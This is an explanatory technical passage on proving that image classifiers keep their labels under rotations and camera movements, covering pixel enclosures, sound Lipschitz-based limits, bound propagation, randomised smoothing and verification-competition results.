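Testing a classifier at selected angles leaves the angles in between unchecked, and VeriVis closes these gaps only for an operator that rounds positions to whole pixels. A proof can cover every angle in the range, even when the operator blends pixel values, without running the classifier on each one.

Most such proofs have two stages. The first encloses the image set in a larger set that is easier to describe, by computing limits on each pixel's value. The second shows that no image in the larger set gets a different label. Because the larger set contains every image in the image set, none of those images can get a different label either.

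### Limits for a single pixel

The simplest limits are each pixel's lowest and highest values over the range. Suppose the edge of a white letter slides across two neighbouring pixels as the camera turns from 0 to 10 degrees. One pixel brightens steadily from 0 (black) to 1 (white) while the other darkens from 1 to 0, so their values always add up to 1. Separate intervals allow each pixel any value from 0 to 1, regardless of the other's value. The enclosure therefore includes pictures in which both pixels are white, which no turn of the camera produces. If a unit in the network switches on when the sum exceeds 1.5, a proof based on these intervals has to allow for the unit switching on, although it never does.

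The remedy is to let the limits depend on the angle. The first pixel equals $\theta/10$ and the second $1-\theta/10$, so the sum is 1 at every angle and the unit stays off. Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, compute limits of this kind for any combination of geometric transformations. Their program, DeepG, puts the value $G(\theta)$ of each pixel between two straight lines:

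$$\underline{w}\,\theta+\underline{b}\ \le\ G(\theta)\ \le\ \overline{w}\,\theta+\overline{b}.$$

Few pixel values change in a straight line. The pixel in the stop-sign example went from black to white and then to grey. In a simplified version, its value rises steadily from 0 at 0 degrees to 1 at 5 degrees, then falls to 0.5 at 10 degrees. The table compares three enclosures by the area between their upper and lower limits, and a smaller area is better.

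| Enclosure | Lower limit | Upper limit | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| One line on each side | $0.05\,\theta$ | 1 | 7.5 |
| Two lines above, one below | $0.05\,\theta$ | the smaller of $0.2\,\theta$ and $1.5-0.1\,\theta$ | 3.75 |

The last enclosure uses piecewise-linear limits, which Batten, Zheng and colleagues introduced for this purpose in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024). Its upper limit follows the curve exactly. The lower limit can't, because the second stage needs a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Batten and colleagues found that two pieces work best for a curve with one sharp bend. If the curve has many bends, the best two pieces are nearly parallel and improve little on a single line.

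### From sampled limits to sound ones

In a real photograph, the curve is too complicated to find the best lines by inspection. Batten and colleagues calculate the pixel's value at randomly chosen angles, then pick the line that stays below all these samples with the smallest average gap. They find the upper limit the same way. The lines are correct at the sampled angles, but the curve may cross them in between, so the limits may not be *sound*, which means correct at every angle in the range.

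Making a sampled limit sound requires a Lipschitz constant, $L$, which is a cap on how fast a quantity can change. Let $J(\theta)$ be the height of the lower line minus the pixel's value, so a positive $J$ means that the line is wrong. If $J$ changes by at most $L$ per degree, then everywhere between two sampled angles $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$

$$J(\theta)\ \le\ \frac{J(\theta_0)+J(\theta_1)}{2}+\frac{L\,|\theta_1-\theta_0|}{2}.$$

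Suppose the line is 0.02 below the curve at one sample and 0.04 below it at the next, one degree away, and $L$ is 0.1. The formula gives $-0.03+0.05=0.02$, so the line could be too high by as much as 0.02 somewhere between them. The program splits the interval and samples the midpoint. If the line is 0.03 below the curve there, the formula gives 0 for the first half and $-0.01$ for the second, so the line is never above the curve in this interval. The program keeps splitting intervals until its upper bound on the violation is within a chosen tolerance of the worst violation it has found. It then lowers the whole line by that violation plus the tolerance, which makes the limit sound.

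For a camera movement, $L$ depends on how fast the source position moves across the original photograph and how sharply the brightness changes there. In the earlier yaw example, with its focal length of 1,000 pixels, the source position moves about 17.6 pixels per degree. If it crosses a row of thin black and white stripes, the pixel can switch between black and white many times within one degree, and no small set of lines will follow its brightness closely. In a picture a tenth as wide and high, the source position moves only 1.8 pixels per degree. This is probably one reason most published proofs of this kind are for tiny pictures.

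Durand and colleagues extended the method from flat rotations, shears and shifts to homographies, which required new formulas for $L$. They also corrected the original program, which missed some angles where the steepest change could occur. Missing those angles can make $L$ too small, and the resulting proof may then be wrong. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, their version took 99 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture instead of 910. For rotations of up to 20 degrees, its enclosures were up to 7% smaller.

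### From the pixels to the label

The second stage compares the scores that the network gives to the classes. For a stop sign and each other class $i$, the program has to find

$$\gamma_i=\min\,(y_{\text{stop}}-y_i)$$

over all images in the enclosure. If every $\gamma_i$ is positive, "stop" always has the highest score and the label can't change.

Bound propagation calculates a guaranteed lower limit for $\gamma_i$ by passing the enclosure through the network layer by layer. Weighted sums are easy to handle because a weighted sum of linear limits is also linear. The activation function is harder. It is usually ReLU, which has a bend at 0 because it replaces negative values by 0 and leaves the others unchanged. If a unit's input $z$ can lie anywhere between $-1$ and 3, the method uses the straight line $0.75(z+1)$ as an upper limit on the output. At $z=0$ this allows an output of 0.75, although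 the true output is 0. Such errors build up over the layers, and the final limit may be negative even though the true $\gamma_i$ is positive, so a negative limit does not show whether $\gamma_i$ is positive.

An exact solver avoids the approximation by treating each unit as either off or on and working through the combinations. A network with $n$ undecided units can have up to $2^n$ combinations. The solver can rule out many at once, but large networks still take too long. The best current programs start with bound propagation and split units into the two cases only where necessary.

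DeepG passed its enclosures to DeepPoly, a bound-propagation program, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes. Batten and colleagues used an exact solver, VENUS, and compared their results with DeepG's.

| Test | DeepG | Exact solver, single lines | Exact solver, piecewise lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 30-degree rotation | 87.8% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2-degree rotation with 2% shear | 54.2% | 65.0% | 66.0% |

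Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 therefore came from the second stage. Better enclosures helped more over wide ranges. With a small convolutional network and rotations of up to 10 degrees, piecewise limits raised the certified share of 50 digits from 20% to 48%.

### Camera movements on three datasets

Durand and colleagues tested networks from a verification competition on 100 images from each of three datasets. The table lists the percentage of images for which they proved that the network gives the correct label over the whole range.

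| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5 degrees | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0 to 5 degrees | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0 to 5 degrees | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward, 0 to 1 metre | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 metre | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 metre | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Results were best for roll and sideways movement. Under the assumptions of this test, these amount to a flat rotation and a shear, and Durand and colleagues point out that both are common in training. Pitch and yaw change the perspective, an effect that is rarely reproduced in ordinary training pictures.

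The certified share for MNIST fell quickly as the yaw range grew, from 76% at 1 degree to 57% at 3 degrees, 25% at 5 degrees and 0% at 10 degrees. Part of this drop comes from the method, because wider ranges produce curves with more bends and looser limits. The standard remedy is to split the range. A proof for 0 to 5 degrees and another for 5 to 10 together cover 0 to 10, and each can use tighter limits. The 30-degree MNIST result of 92.9% in the previous table came from ten separate proofs of 3 degrees each. That result was for flat rotations and a different network, so it doesn't show that splitting would raise the 0% here to a similar level. Splitting also requires a separate enclosure and solver run for each part.

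The fill used for the empty edges of a turned picture made a modest difference. For CIFAR-10 pictures under yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, Durand and colleagues certified 34% with black edges, 33% with grey, 35% with content wrapped around from the opposite side, and 42% with repeated edge pixels or a mirror image. At 5 degrees, every fill gave between 7% and 9%. Replacing black edges with mirrored ones on the traffic signs changed nothing, so the artificial black border wasn't the only obstacle there.

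Durand and colleagues could certify only 1% of the runway classifier's test images for rotations of up to 1 degree, and 16% for movements of up to 10 centimetres. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sideways movement of 10 centimetres shifts a point 300 metres away by a third of a pixel, which nobody would notice by eye. They describe the classifier's robustness as limited and point out that its developers had not trained it to be robust. But the low share could also come partly from loose limits.

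Training can make networks easier to certify. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, wrote a verifier for graphics processors that is between 60 and 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, which makes it practical to check enclosures during training. They report the best certified robustness of the time on several datasets and the first such proof for a self-driving network. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, report that their program, Super-DeepG, computes enclosures more precisely and efficiently than earlier methods for rotation, scaling, shear and translation. Because these transformations are all flat, Super-DeepG doesn't replace the homography method for yaw and pitch.

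### Not certified and shown to fail

An image may go uncertified even when the classifier labels every changed version of it correctly. The solver may run out of time, or it may find a misclassified picture that lies inside the enclosure but outside the image set. Even an exact solver can find such a picture, because its answer is exact only for the enclosure.

Batten and colleagues sheared 50 digits and checked a small two-layer network. With single-line limits, the solver certified 20% of the digits and found counterexamples for 80%. With piecewise limits, it certified 26% and found counterexamples for 74%. If both runs used the same digits, at least three moved from "falsified" to "verified". The proof with piecewise limits rules out a wrong label under any shear in the range, so the earlier counterexamples for those digits must have been images that no such shear produces.

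When the limits depend on the angle, the solver's counterexample includes a value of $\theta$. To check the counterexample, an engineer can apply the real operator at this angle, which gives a picture $T(x,\theta)$ that does belong to the image set, and run the classifier on it. If the classifier mislabels the picture, the failure is genuine. If not, the question remains open, and the engineer can split the range at that angle and try again.

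The 0% for traffic signs also needs careful interpretation. Of the 600 checks (100 images under six movements), 178 timed out and so established neither safety nor failure. In the others, the solver presumably found a wrong label somewhere in the enclosure, or the network had mislabelled the original image. Durand and colleagues take the zero as further evidence that these networks are fragile, because earlier work had found them vulnerable to simple pixel changes. That is plausible, but an engineer deciding whether to replace the network would want to know the angles at which it misreads a sign.

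### A guarantee from random draws

Randomised smoothing scales to larger networks by giving up certainty. It builds a new classifier $M$ from the original network $N$. To label a picture $x$, $M$ draws many manipulation parameters $\delta$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, runs $N$ on each $T(x,\delta)$, and returns the most common label. The version for image transformations is called transformation-specific smoothing (TSS).

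Suppose $N$ answers "stop" with probability $p$ over these draws, and the camera then turns by $\theta$ degrees. If turns simply add up, the new draws follow the same bell curve moved by $\theta$. In the worst case, all the angles with wrong labels lie together on the side towards which the curve moves. Even then, the probability of "stop" is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{|\theta|}{\sigma}\right),$$

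where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. This stays above one half, so "stop" still wins the vote, as long as $|\theta|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

The program estimates $p$ because its exact value is unknown. If $\sigma=5$ degrees and all 1,000 draws give "stop", then $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, because a lower $p$ would produce this result less than once in 1,000 times. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.993)$ is about 2.46, the label holds for turns of up to $5\times 2.46=12.3$ degrees in either direction.

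The engineer chooses the 99.9% confidence level, which means that random sampling can make the estimate of $p$ too high in up to one run in 1,000. The certificate from such a run may be false. If the estimate is right, the label holds at all the angles, not just 99.9% of them. Batten and colleagues therefore call such certificates probabilistic, in contrast to their own.

The guarantee also covers only $M$, so the original network $N$ may still misread the sign at 3.7 degrees. The car is protected only if it takes the vote on every picture it classifies. At the 5.9 milliseconds per image measured for VGG-19, one thousand runs would take about 6 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second would travel almost 180 metres. Faster hardware or fewer draws would shorten this time, but fewer draws would make the vote less certain.

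Rotating a real pixel image twice only approximately matches rotating it once by the total angle, so a full proof has to account for the error from cropping and interpolation. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues (not the Hu and colleagues who measured human thresholds) have developed smoothing methods for camera movement, but Durand and colleagues note that these need a point cloud of the scene. A carmaker could scan a test track to get one, but it could not scan every road its cars will drive on.

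### Camera motion in the verification competitions

An annual competition compares programs that prove or refute claims about neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 programs and 30 benchmarks. The bound-propagation program α,β-CROWN won both years. Many of the image benchmarks use norm balls, but two that appeared in both years model changes closer to those an engineer would list.

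One benchmark is MetaRoom, which Hanjiang Hu and colleagues built from indoor scenes with dense point clouds. A small network sorts each picture into one of 20 classes while the camera moves along one axis or turns about another. The other benchmark uses handwritten digits and a generative network trained to imitate shear. Its tolerated range is a ball in the generator's code, as in the work of Wong and Kolter. The table gives the 2026 results of α,β-CROWN for these two benchmarks and a third on German traffic signs, which allows every pixel value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels.

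| Benchmark | Claims | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom camera movement | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Learned shear on digits | 72 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Pixel changes on traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Two other programs matched the MetaRoom result, and five others also settled every claim about shear. On traffic signs, the second-best program refuted 22 claims and the third-best refuted only one. The traffic-sign networks are unusual because their weights are mostly limited to $-1$ and $+1$, which saves memory and energy.

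MetaRoom's 93% is much higher than the results of Durand and colleagues, but it covers only tiny movements. Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees as examples. A 5-degree range is 10,000 times as wide as a turn of 0.00025 degrees in either direction, and vibration alone would move a car's camera further. MetaRoom also gives each pixel a separate interval, which is the loosest enclosure. The programs never receive the camera angle, so the six refutations may involve pictures that the camera can't take. The benchmark compares solvers fairly, but it gives little evidence of how a robot's classifier copes with movement.

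The competition also gives some evidence of how reliable the proof programs are. A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a right one earns, but in 2026 the organisers still recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote over two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second and had none. A clean record doesn't prove that a program is correct, because the organisers usually learn that a claimed proof is wrong only when another program finds a valid counterexample. In the long term, they want to require programs to supply proofs that others can check.

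Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the network on a car's processor rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues warn that a picture very close to the boundary between two classes can get different labels depending on the software and hardware. A carmaker should therefore ask for a margin somewhat above zero and check that the processor's rounding errors are smaller than that margin.

### One image, one operator and one range

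If the program is correct, a certificate covers one original image, the operator as programmed and the stated range. A certificate for yaw between 0 and 5 degrees does not extend to 5.1 degrees, to the next photograph of the same sign, or to the same photograph with dirt on the lens. A combined claim about yaw and dirt needs an enclosure in which both parameters vary together. Splitting each parameter's range into ten parts then requires 100 proofs per photograph.

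A proof also doesn't establish that the operator matches what a camera records. For a sideways movement, Durand and colleagues' benchmark tests use the shear that suits level ground, but an upright sign facing the camera would shift without shearing. If their program treats traffic signs like the other pictures, its sideways test models a sign painted on the road. A certificate from that test would be mathematically valid but would not cover a sign on a post. Their yaw, pitch and roll tests don't have this problem, because the mapping for a pure rotation doesn't depend on the plane being viewed.

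Ghalan and colleagues' fog formula had the same kind of weakness, and no solver could have detected it, because a solver receives only the formula.
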